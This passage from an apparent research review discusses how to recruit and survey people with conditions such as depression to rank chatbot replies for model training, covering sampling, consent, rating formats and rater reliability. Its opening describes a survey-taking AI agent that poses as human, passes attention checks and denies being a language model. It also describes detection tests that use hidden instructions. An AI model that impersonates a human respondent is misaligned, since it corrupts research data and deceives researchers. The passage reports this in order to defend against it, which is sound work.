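An AI agent can claim to have had depression as easily as a person can. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that completes whole surveys. It has a fictional age, income and education, keeps a record of its answers so that later ones fit, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless respondents. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

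Westwood showed what such an agent can do, not how many are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he ran together people who get help from a chatbot, people who give an agent a link to a survey, and agents that live on a panel without human involvement. An agent of the last kind would need a credible account and a long record of normal behaviour, and Westwood didn't test whether it could manage that. (One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.)

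Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then used the five that caught many agents and hardly any people. These included checks of typing patterns, hidden instructions that only software should read, and questions that AI systems can answer but people usually can't. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI. That was 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). MTurk has announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

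A study that Prolific funded found much less. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Unlike the other study, Prolific's sampled people with high approval ratings. Some of those who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests may also have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers. Both studies suggest avoiding MTurk, but they don't settle how bad the other platforms are.

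Zhang and colleagues think that few agents escaped the tests, partly because of cost. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that avoided detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. Cost is less of a deterrent in lived experience research, which often pays more. Gray and colleagues cite a $10 or $20 gift card as a typical reward for an online survey, which would be enough for the expert's agent to make a profit.

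The test based on typing patterns worked best, but dragging five replies into order involves no typing, so a ranking study would need at least one written answer to use it. The tests may also mistake disabled people for machines. Someone who dictates would produce few keystrokes, and a screen reader might read the hidden instructions aloud to a blind participant, who would then follow them. The 2.4% false alarm rate could be much higher in a study of people with sight loss.

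A rater may also paste the replies into a chatbot and copy its ranking, which Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying text doesn't prove that someone used AI. But if even a tenth of raters let a chatbot decide, the developer is partly training a model on another model's preferences. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, observe that an agent can answer fluently about a shampoo it has never used, and it could do the same about a stay on a hospital ward.

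### How the sample changes which model wins

PRISM suggests how easily a sample of genuine people can still favour the wrong model. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each person chose what to talk about, and up to four of 21 language models replied to the opening message. The participant then scored each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For Britain and the United States, the researchers used samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with up to 100 places each.

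The resulting dataset is broader than most earlier ones but far from representative of the world's population. About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a university degree, and 42% were born in Britain or the United States. All had to be fluent in English. Even the census-matched samples differed somewhat from the latest census figures, and the researchers only partly corrected these differences.

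The models' rankings depended on who judged them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than among participants as a whole, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the researchers found that samples of only 100 people gave noisy rankings, and the African group was barely larger. People also talked about different things, and a model that did well on controversial subjects could do badly on ordinary ones.

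Kirk and colleagues then tested how the choice of model depends on who is asked. They drew groups at random from one of the census-matched samples, selected the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how happy everyone would be with it. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 picked worse models more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have considered the all-white groups an improvement.

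People with an uncommon condition are in the same position as the non-white participants. A model could become less suitable for people with psychosis while its average rating went up, because a general sample includes so few of them. PRISM can't show whether this happens, since its demographic questions didn't cover illness or disability. It does suggest that asking such people separately is worthwhile, but also that there is a limit, because no single model pleased everyone. Even the most popular choice for Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models shown.

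### Quotas and weighting

Researchers usually correct a lopsided sample with quotas or weighting. With quotas, they reserve places for each group and turn people away once that group is full. The survey behind *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity in every state. With weighting, researchers accept whoever comes and then count some answers more than others.

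Suppose 100 people who have had an eating disorder rank replies, and only 10 are men, but the researchers believe men make up a quarter of everyone affected. They can correct for this by giving each man a weight of 2.5 and each woman a weight of about 0.83. The men then supply a quarter of the result, but that quarter still comes from only 10 people. If one of them is an impostor, his rankings count three times as much as any woman's.

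Weighting also works only if the men who answered resemble the men who didn't. If most men with eating disorders are too ashamed to join a study, the 10 who did join may be unusually open, and giving their answers more weight won't show what the others think. If a group is missing altogether, there are no answers to weight. PRISM has a similar problem with regions. 94% of its participants from the Middle East were born in Israel, so giving the region more weight would mostly amplify Israelis' views.

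Both methods require data on the make-up of the whole group. A census can supply the number of women over 65, but not the number of people who have self-harmed and never told a doctor. Researchers have to estimate the make-up of such a group, often from clinic records that leave out the same people the study missed.

Getting the proportions right matters less if raters are chosen for what they know, since a few people who were detained in hospital, recruited through a quota, may be enough to spot a harmful reply. If raters are chosen because people like them deserve a say, researchers should admit when they can't get the proportions right.

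### Distress, pay, consent and privacy

People who rank replies to distressing messages have to read the messages and some bad replies, since a ranking without bad replies would teach the model little. A survivor of rape might read a stranger's account of an assault like her own, followed by a reply that asks what the stranger had been drinking. In PRISM's consent form, Kirk and colleagues warned participants that the models might produce harmful language and compared the risk to that of using ChatGPT. That comparison was fair for a study in which participants picked their own topics, but it wouldn't be for one in which researchers choose the messages.

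Researchers can describe each message in a line before showing it, limit how many a person reads in one sitting, and name someone to contact afterwards. Most importantly, they can let people skip messages without losing pay. PRISM's participants could stop whenever they liked but received nothing for a stage they didn't finish, so a person who became upset near the end of a stage had a reason to carry on. People will tend to skip the messages closest to their own experience, where their judgement would be most valuable. Still, it seems better to accept and record these gaps than to collect rankings from people who felt trapped.

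PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Some organisations of people with lived experience want much higher rates, to reflect what their members contribute. Gray and colleagues found studies that paid up to 100 Australian dollars for an interview. They point out that higher pay attracts impostors, and suggest that researchers consider a prize draw. A draw would put off some fraudsters but leave most genuine raters unpaid for difficult work. Recruiting through a charity that knows its members deals with this risk more fairly, though it reaches fewer people.

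People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Someone may be glad to help a university study loneliness but object to helping train a company's product. PRISM's participants agreed to research use and to the public release of their data without their names. The consent form didn't mention training models, yet the dataset's terms allow people to use it to develop AI systems, and the licence on participants' own words permits commercial use. A clearer form would say that a model may learn from the answers, who might own the model, and whether it might be sold.

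Withdrawing data is difficult once it has been published or used for training. Participants in PRISM had 14 days to take back their data, and the researchers also offer to remove a person's entries from the published dataset on request. Neither option helps much once other people have downloaded a copy. Deleting a ranking also doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it, and undoing that influence would usually require retraining the model. Researchers could hold the data back for a few months before any training starts, to at least give people time to change their minds.

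Removing names doesn't always hide people's identities, especially in small groups. In PRISM, 23 countries of birth had just one participant each. Anyone who knew that a colleague from one of those countries took part could guess which answers were hers. The researchers' terms forbid identifying participants, but they accept that some risk remains. The danger is greater if the record also shows that she has had psychosis. Researchers can publish age bands and regions instead of exact details, leave out written comments, or release the data only to people who sign an agreement. Each of these steps makes the data less useful to others, including those who want to know whether women and men with psychosis rank replies differently.

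### The charge of extraction

Critics argue that even careful, well-paid surveys can be extractive, taking what researchers need from a group and giving little back. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) draws on work in Lombardijen, a neglected part of Rotterdam that many researchers had already visited. It describes "drive-by" research, in which researchers collect data and disappear, often without any benefit to the residents, who have become alienated from universities and government. People with a rare or much-studied condition could come to feel the same about requests to rank chatbot replies.

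Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, take the criticism further. They note that annotators under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants, so hiring a more varied group may not bring in more varied views. They also argue that most projects of this kind consult people but give them no power over the finished model. Their example is *Collective Constitutional AI*, a public vote run by Anthropic, which adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. They are less critical of how STELA, a project that used focus groups, treated its participants, but they also class it as consultation.

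Kirk and colleagues paid participants and credited their contribution, and many wrote to say they had enjoyed the task or learned from it. But the researchers concede that this participation was "thin", because they couldn't let anybody change a model already in use and the participants won't share in any profits.

This doesn't obviously make a survey exploitative. A person who spends an hour ranking replies for decent pay, and knows what the rankings are for, has made an ordinary bargain. The complaint is stronger when researchers present the survey as giving a community a voice, or when they ask the same few people repeatedly and never tell them what came of it.

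Wang, Epps and colleagues offer one alternative in *AI for Abolition?*. They are designing an AI system for people who practise restorative and transformative justice, which deal with harm by means other than punishment. They interviewed nine practitioners and later brought six of them together to check whether the researchers had understood them. The values from these discussions became the standards for judging models. One standard is whether a reply avoids words like "punishment" and "shame". Annotators will choose between pairs of replies and rate each one against the standards. The researchers plan to use the simplest and most accessible model that meets the practitioners' needs, because the practitioners have little money.

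This answers the complaint about power better than a larger fee would, because the practitioners helped decide what counts as a good reply before anyone compared replies. But it is slow, involves very few people, and hasn't yet produced a system that anyone can judge. The arrangement also depends on the researchers being free to choose the model. A university team collecting rankings for a company can share its findings with the raters and pay them properly, but it can't promise them influence over the product unless the company has agreed beforehand.

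## What should people be asked to rank, and in what format?

Suppose researchers have recruited 200 people who have had depression, and each can spend an hour judging replies to messages. The researchers could ask them to score every reply, choose between two, or rank five. They also decide on the messages, the replies and the wording of the question. Any of these decisions can change what a model learns from the same people.

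### Ratings

In a rating task, the rater scores one reply at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. Five replies take only five judgements, and the rater doesn't have to keep the other replies in mind. A score also shows whether a reply is any good. If all five replies to a message about self-harm score 1, the developer knows that none of them should reach a user, whereas a ranking would still put one of them first.

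However, people use scales differently, and one rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. Scores also bunch together. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored a small language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a 7. A reward model can't learn which of two replies is better if both scored 7. A scale with fewer points produces more ties, and may change how a trained model handles disagreement between raters.

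### Pairwise comparisons and full rankings

In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two replies, so it doesn't matter how generous she is with scores. But her choice is recorded the same way whether she finds one reply slightly less irritating or thinks it could save a life. Comparing every pair among five replies takes ten choices, and the rater reads each reply four times. Her choices can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

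A full ranking of five replies is efficient because it gives all ten pairwise comparisons after a single reading. It also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), although it may only hide them. The middle of the ranking is less reliable, because people usually know which reply they would want and which they would hate, but may order the rest more or less at random. Longer lists and nearly identical replies make this worse. When researchers split the ranking into pairs, "third beats fourth" counts as much as "first beats fifth". Reading five long replies and holding them in mind is also hard for someone whose illness affects their concentration.

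Researchers can reduce the guessing by allowing ties. They can also ask raters to draw a line under the last reply that would be acceptable to send, which restores some of the information a score would give.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, raters see a small set of options, usually three to five, and pick only the best and the worst, so they don't have to do the harder work of ordering the ones in between. With five options, these two choices settle seven of the ten pairs, because the best beats the other four and the middle three all beat the worst.

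The method is most useful for long lists, such as 15 criteria, which few people could rank sensibly in one go. Researchers divide the list into small overlapping sets. An item's score is the number of times the rater chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a man who has had depression judges four qualities of a reply in sets of three:

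| Qualities shown | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, accuracy, practical advice | Warmth | Practical advice |
| Warmth, accuracy, brevity | Accuracy | Brevity |
| Warmth, practical advice, brevity | Warmth | Brevity |
| Accuracy, practical advice, brevity | Accuracy | Brevity |

Each quality appeared three times. He chose warmth and accuracy as best twice each and never as worst, so both score 2/3, or about 0.67. Practical advice scores −0.33 and brevity −1. Warmth and accuracy tie because he contradicted himself, putting warmth above accuracy in the first set and accuracy above warmth in the second. A single ranking might have forced him to choose between them and hidden his uncertainty.

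These scores are only relative. Brevity has the lowest possible score, but he may still quite like short replies. If the researchers added a quality he cared about even less, brevity's score would rise without any change in his opinion. The sets also become repetitive, and with only four items, a plain ranking would have been quicker.

### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that each combine several features. Health economists use the method to find out what patients would give up for, say, a shorter wait. It suits decisions that involve trade-offs, such as how much personal information to give a chatbot in return for tailored advice. The 17 people with depression interviewed for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) wanted such advice but were wary of sharing the details the chatbot would need.

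A rater in such an experiment might choose between a chatbot that remembers past conversations by storing them on a company's servers for a year and one that forgets everything immediately. The next pair would combine memory, storage and other features differently. After many choices, the researchers estimate a weight for each feature. In the usual model, a chatbot's value *V* is the sum of its features' weights, and the chance that someone picks chatbot A over chatbot B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)). If memory adds 0.8 and a year's storage subtracts 1.2, a chatbot with both has a value 0.4 lower than one with neither, so the chance that someone picks it over the other is about 40%. A ranking of criteria could show that people care about both memory and privacy, but not how much of one they would trade for the other.

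Five features with three versions each make 243 possible bundles. Each rater can see only a few, so researchers need many raters to estimate the weights. Choosing between bundles is tiring, so people may look at one feature and ignore the rest. The method also shares the main weakness of ranking criteria. Most people would pick a "very warm" chatbot over a "fairly warm" one, but a developer still wouldn't know which sentences they find warm, and would have no texts to train a reward model on.

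### When ratings and comparisons conflict

The choice of format matters partly because different formats often produce different rankings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from the 1970s in which people chose one option but gave a higher score to the one they had turned down.

Bansal and colleagues looked for the same conflict in judgements of AI answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" allowed. They then checked whether people chose the answer with the higher score. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons by human raters.

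That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes every case in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of comparisons. But both formats produced a winner in only about 42% of comparisons, and they contradicted each other in about a third of those.

Some of the conflict between formats is ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choices with the majority of three others, they agreed only 62.7% of the time, even counting it as half an agreement when just one side had said "equal". The conflicts also tended to involve answers of similar quality. But some raters' explanations suggest that the format itself had an effect. In one case, raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull. Raters scoring the answers separately marked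 the dense one down, partly because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. Raters seem to have paid more attention to style when they saw the answers side by side, and more to the task when they saw one alone.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which the two formats agreed much better. Raters scored two replies on several qualities, then chose between them and said whether their choice was slightly better, better or much better. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the raters made both judgements in one sitting, so they could remember their scores and may have wanted to seem consistent. The researchers had also discarded the 10% of pairs on which raters differed most.

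Even so, comparisons revealed differences that the scores did not. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. For someone ranking replies to a message about depression, such a difference might be one clumsy sentence in an otherwise sound reply.

It isn't clear how much this matters for training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model picks the better of two replies. The best model trained on scores got 93.0%, and the best trained only on comparisons got 92.7%. A model trained first on the scores and then on the comparisons got 93.7%. The comparison model scored about one point lower when its training ignored how strongly raters preferred a reply. RewardBench covers general chat, safety, maths and coding, so it may not measure the differences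 that matter in emotional support. But the results suggest that a developer who already has good ratings can still use them, and that it is worth asking raters how much better the preferred reply is.

The format used to test a finished model can also affect the result. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained system 39.2%. The language model without either reward model won 33.9% of the time. When people scored the answers instead, the score-trained system did very slightly better than the comparison-trained one. A team that trains a chatbot on survivors' rankings and then asks survivors to rank its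 replies may therefore overestimate how well it does. It would be safer to have some of them score the replies one at a time as well.

### The wording of the question

"Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which reply gives better advice?" can get different answers, because people may prefer a comforting reply that gives bad advice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wording changes people's choices, using a simple computer game instead of text. A vehicle crossed a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching its goal. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths. One path might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. Similarly, a lottery winner has a better outcome than a loser, but buying the ticket was probably still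 a mistake.

Some participants saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Others were asked either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly towards the path with more points, while asking about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. With only nine people for each wording, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording moved people significantly towards a way of judging that the researchers hadn't intended. Researchers should therefore test even carefully chosen wording before using it.

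Training the raters worked better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate either the points earned or the quality of the decisions, and their choices followed the rule they had learned. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged paths in another, they still applied the simpler rule but not the harder one. The researchers suspect people were tired by then.

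In the game, this training didn't have to change what people valued, because the researchers had told them what everything was worth. Nobody can assign such values to replies to a rape survivor. If a developer teaches survivors to rank replies by a rule, the rankings may mostly reflect the rule rather than the survivors' own knowledge, which was the reason for asking them. It seems reasonable to train people in how the task works, using practice examples about something harmless, but not in how to judge the replies.

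Raters can also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking each person the same question twice wouldn't reveal this, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. If raters disagree because they understood the question differently, the survey needs rewriting, but if they disagree because they want different things, the chatbot may need to adapt to its user.

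### Best for me, or best for people like me

"Which reply is best?" is ambiguous because the reply could be for the rater today, the rater at their lowest point, or other people who are in that state now. A woman who was only ever annoyed by helpline numbers might rank a reply last for herself because it includes one, but first for a stranger because she knows people who needed it.

A chatbot that adapts to each user should learn from raters' judgments of which reply is "best for me." Those judgments may also be better for training a chatbot that treats everyone alike, even though "best for people like me" sounds more suitable. Asking about "people like me" makes raters guess about people they have never met, and 200 people's answers about themselves may well describe the group better than their guesses about it. The argument for asking about others is stronger when safety is at stake, since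 someone who wasn't harmed by a risky reply may still know how it could have gone wrong.

Raters may also start thinking about other people without being asked to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. A survivor who knows that her ranking will train a chatbot might put the most cautious reply first, even if she would have found it cold. People need to know the purpose to consent, so researchers can't hide it. But they can name the intended reader in the question, and ask about both readers for a few messages to see how much the answers differ.

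### The replies people can choose from

Raters can rank only the replies they are shown. If all five replies to a message about loneliness offer sympathy and then a list of tips, a rater who would rather have been asked a question can't show that in the ranking. Even with a perfect sample of raters, the researchers would learn only which list of tips people prefer to the others.

Language models tend to produce this sort of sameness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) compared the replies people want with those models write. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. Three of the replies differed along one dimension of values, with two at opposite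 ends and one in between. The fourth was the usual reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

Most of the requests concerned one of two dimensions that researchers have used to describe differences in values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge the values in each answer. The answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

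Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person made only about seven choices on each dimension, and people choosing at random would also have been scattered around the middle. But noise doesn't explain why the models leaned so heavily one way. When a model independently wrote four replies to a request, on average only 15% of these sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help.

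Zhang and colleagues got more varied replies by asking a single model to write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Writing them together lets the model make each reply different from the ones before it. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then checked whether models could learn from these more varied sets. They took the opening messages from PRISM, paired them with different sets of replies, and had GPT-4o pick the reply closest to a particular value. Models fine-tuned on independently written replies hardly moved towards that value, even when the replies were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the varied sets beat their original versions roughly 70% to 90% of the time. These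 results show that a preference is hard to learn from replies that don't differ in the relevant way. But because GPT-4o both chose the training replies and judged the results, the test can't show that people with those values would have liked the new models.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At each step, a rater chose one of four replies, which gives three pairs for training. For the first message in a conversation, three of the replies came from the new method and the fourth was Llama's usual reply.

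A study of depression would need replies that differ in other ways, such as whether they ask questions or give advice, whether they name the illness, and whether they suggest medication, therapy or neither. An instruction to represent "diverse values" might produce a religious reply and a secular one that both go straight to advice. Researchers could list the differences they want in the instruction, then show a few sets of replies to people who have had depression and ask what is missing. They should be wary of adding an obviously terrible reply for contrast, because everyone would rank it last and the model would learn little from the four of the ten pairs that include it.

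### Fixed scenarios and people's own questions

Raters for Community Alignment judged replies to messages the researchers had set and to messages of their own. With fixed messages, many people can judge the same replies, so researchers can see where raters disagree. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 messages in the dataset. When raters write their own messages, usually only one person judges each set of replies, but the messages cover subjects the researchers didn't think of.

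Yoo and colleagues' interviews show how much a fixed list of scenarios can miss. Participants talked to Zenny, a GPT-4o chatbot, about up to four scenarios taken from research on living with depression: setting small goals, telling someone they trusted about their depression, getting out of the house, and finding a new therapist. They could also ask a question of their own, and nine did. Three of those questions were about medication, which none of the scenarios mentioned. Another participant asked how to get used to merging onto the freeway, because her fear of driving limited how far she could travel. Her question is related to getting out of the house, but a researcher probably wouldn't include it in a scenario.

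People also know more when they judge replies to their own questions. The woman who was afraid of driving knew what she had already tried, and she could judge whether the advice suited her without having to imagine someone else's situation. But a real question may reveal the person's diagnosis, drugs or family troubles. People who are calm during a study may also not ask the questions they would ask when distressed at night.

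A project could use both kinds in turn. A first group of participants would write questions, and the researchers would remove identifying details and get permission to reuse them. A larger group could then rank replies to the same questions. Their rankings would be comparable, as with fixed scenarios, and the questions would be more likely to cover medication.

### Discussion instead of ranking

A ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), collected those reasons through discussion instead. The researchers ran eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, two for each of four populations: women (12 people), Southeast Asian people (12), African Americans (11) and Latino people (9). They chose these populations for their history of marginalisation, not for a particular experience such as illness or abuse,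 but the method would also suit people with such experiences.

Before each session, participants read six to nine short conversations between a user and a chatbot. Working alone, they scored each one from 1 to 7 for how appropriate it was, and explained their scores. The group then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and everyone scored them again without seeing the others' scores. Scoring first lets quieter people form an opinion before a confident person speaks, and the private second score makes it easier for them to keep it.

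In one conversation, someone from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot first says they are likely to be eligible, then rules them out because they have worked in industry for five years. Two participants raised concerns that a low score would not have recorded. One said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. The other worried that cost might already be an obstacle and that the answer would discourage the user from applying.

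Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules, merged those that overlapped, and had outside experts check the wording against what participants had said. One of the 38 final rules was that a chatbot should not dismiss or minimise the user's feelings or experience. The rules had different priorities from those that AI companies had published. When the researchers sorted all the rules by subject, 21% of STELA's rules concerned impartiality, compared with none of those for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Avoiding harm made up 11% of STELA's rules, 30% of Claude's and 73% of Llama 2's.

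The choice of conversations probably explains part of this. The researchers had generated them from themes of hateful or stereotyped speech, so impartiality was bound to come up. They had also left out blatantly harmful replies to spare the participants, who therefore had little reason to ask for a rule against such replies. Participants didn't write the rules or have to agree on them. With only four to six people in a session, a rule might come from a single remark, and the final list doesn't show how many people would support it.

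STELA's scores would be little use for training a reward model. Even if all 44 people had scored nine conversations, there would be fewer than 400 first scores, and participants never compared two replies to the same message. A developer who wanted to train on the rules would need people or another model to apply them. The participants' suggestions for better replies are closer to training data, though Bergman and colleagues used them only to write rules. A researcher could write out a suggested reply, check it with the person who proposed it, and pair it with the chatbot's original as the preferred and rejected texts.

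Written reasons may not help a reward model much, even when there are plenty of them. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues trained some models to write an explanation before picking a reply. These models scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for similar models that learned only the choice. The dataset was small and general, and more structured explanations might have worked better. For now, the reasons people give seem most useful to survey designers.

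### Interviews before the survey

A survey can only measure the criteria its designers include. If 200 people rank empathy, safety and accuracy, their rankings can't show that most of them would have put something else first. By interviewing a dozen people beforehand, the designers can find the missing criterion in time to add it.

The interviews by Yoo and colleagues suggest several possible criteria for ranking. One participant objected when Zenny told her to look for a therapist on her insurer's website, because she knew from experience that insurers list whoever is in the network and can't say who is good. A survey about accuracy alone would have missed her complaint, since the website does list therapists. A better criterion might be whether the advice would work for someone who tried it. Another participant remembered ChatGPT telling her that about 80% of people with borderline personality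 disorder die by suicide. She thought it had confused deaths with attempts. Her story suggests a separate criterion for frightening claims, since a false statistic like that could do far more damage than a wrong opening time.

Participants also liked having their feelings acknowledged but doubted that a machine could offer real empathy. A survey with the single criterion "empathy" would combine these two reactions. Someone might rank empathy low because they don't want a chatbot to claim to understand them, and a developer could wrongly conclude that they want a brisker chatbot. It would be better to ask separately about acknowledging feelings and about claiming to share them.

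Researchers can test the new criteria on a few more people before the survey opens. Each person explains a criterion in their own words and uses it to choose between two replies. If some take "supportive" to mean agreeing with the user and others take it to mean practical help, the researchers can replace the word with two plainer phrases.

Interviews can also miss criteria, because people talk about the scenarios they are shown. Yoo and colleagues think their participants looked for information largely because the scenarios asked them to seek advice. None of the four scenarios described an emergency, so the interviews were less likely to produce criteria for a crisis. To address a similar problem, Bergman and colleagues asked participants in each group's first session what was missing from the conversations, and used the answers to prepare the second session. A survey of 200 people could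 do the same by piloting with the first 20, asking them what the replies and criteria left out, and revising both before inviting the other 180.

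## How reliable are the answers, and how many are needed?

Even the right people, ranking well-chosen replies, sometimes give answers that don't reflect what they think. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that AI developers could learn from survey research, which has studied such errors for decades. In the account they use, people answer a question by working out what it means, searching their memory, forming a judgement, and then fitting that judgement to the options. This takes effort, and many people do just enough to reach an acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. A rater who satisfices might read the first two of five replies properly and skim the rest.

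### Order and position

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, but a fifth of raters always pick the reply on the left. If A is always on the left, 68% of raters will choose it. If A is always on the right, only 48% will, and B will seem to be the favourite. If A is on the left in half of the comparisons, it will be chosen 58% of the time, which is close to the true figure. Randomising the sides is easy, but it only reduces the error. Researchers can check for the problem by counting how often the left-hand reply wins, which should be about half the time when the sides are randomised.

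A drag-and-drop ranking starts with the replies in some order, which raters can leave unchanged without any effort. Eckman and colleagues report that people who check a ready-made answer tend to leave mistakes in it. Making raters do more work may not help. Eckman's *Data Quality, Data Centric AI* summarises a study of people reviewing AI suggestions, in which requiring more effort to make corrections led them to accept more mistakes. An empty list that raters fill from the top avoids a default order but takes a few more clicks.

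The order of the messages also affects people's answers. A very hateful post can make the next one seem mild, and a cruel reply could make a cold one look kind. *SurveyMan* (2014), a system for building and checking surveys, gives each respondent a differently randomised version, which lets designers detect where the order changed people's answers. However, with a fully random order, some raters will see the most distressing message first, before they know whether they can cope with the task. Random order also rules out active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item that it predicts will improve the model most.

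### Long and fluent replies

Lambert lists length bias among the difficulties of RLHF. A long reply looks thorough, and people can notice its length more easily than they can check what it says. Someone who is well enough to do a survey may also rate highly a 400-word reply that they couldn't have finished reading when they were ill.

Researchers can count how often the longer reply wins, but longer replies may win because they are better. Showing only replies of similar length avoids this problem, but then people can't express a preference for shorter ones. Researchers can instead keep the lengths varied and estimate the effect of length separately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, predicts people's choices from features that include length and formatting as well as quality. The developer still has to decide whether to correct for a liking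 for length or treat it as a legitimate preference.

### Tiredness and carelessness

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 American members of Prolific label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person used one of five versions of the task. Some labelled all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, while others did the reverse. People applied each label less often when it came second. For offensive language, the share fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Fatigue is one possible explanation.

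When people chose labels for hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, they marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech first. The layout also affected the models that the researchers trained on the labels from each version. The model trained on the single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language.

Shorter sessions reduce fatigue, but researchers then need more people, who may be hard to find if the condition is rare. Researchers can also let raters say that they can't decide. Raters could use this option to avoid difficult choices, though in one experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know".

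Researchers check for careless raters by including items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of responses were, and some pairs were identical. They gave the identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a ranking study, researchers could show the same reply twice and check whether the rater marks the two copies as tied.

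*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. These exclusions, like checks for impostors, can remove the most severely ill people, since poor concentration is a symptom of depression. Researchers can run the analysis with and without the flagged judgements to see whether the results change.

### Respectable answers and high scores

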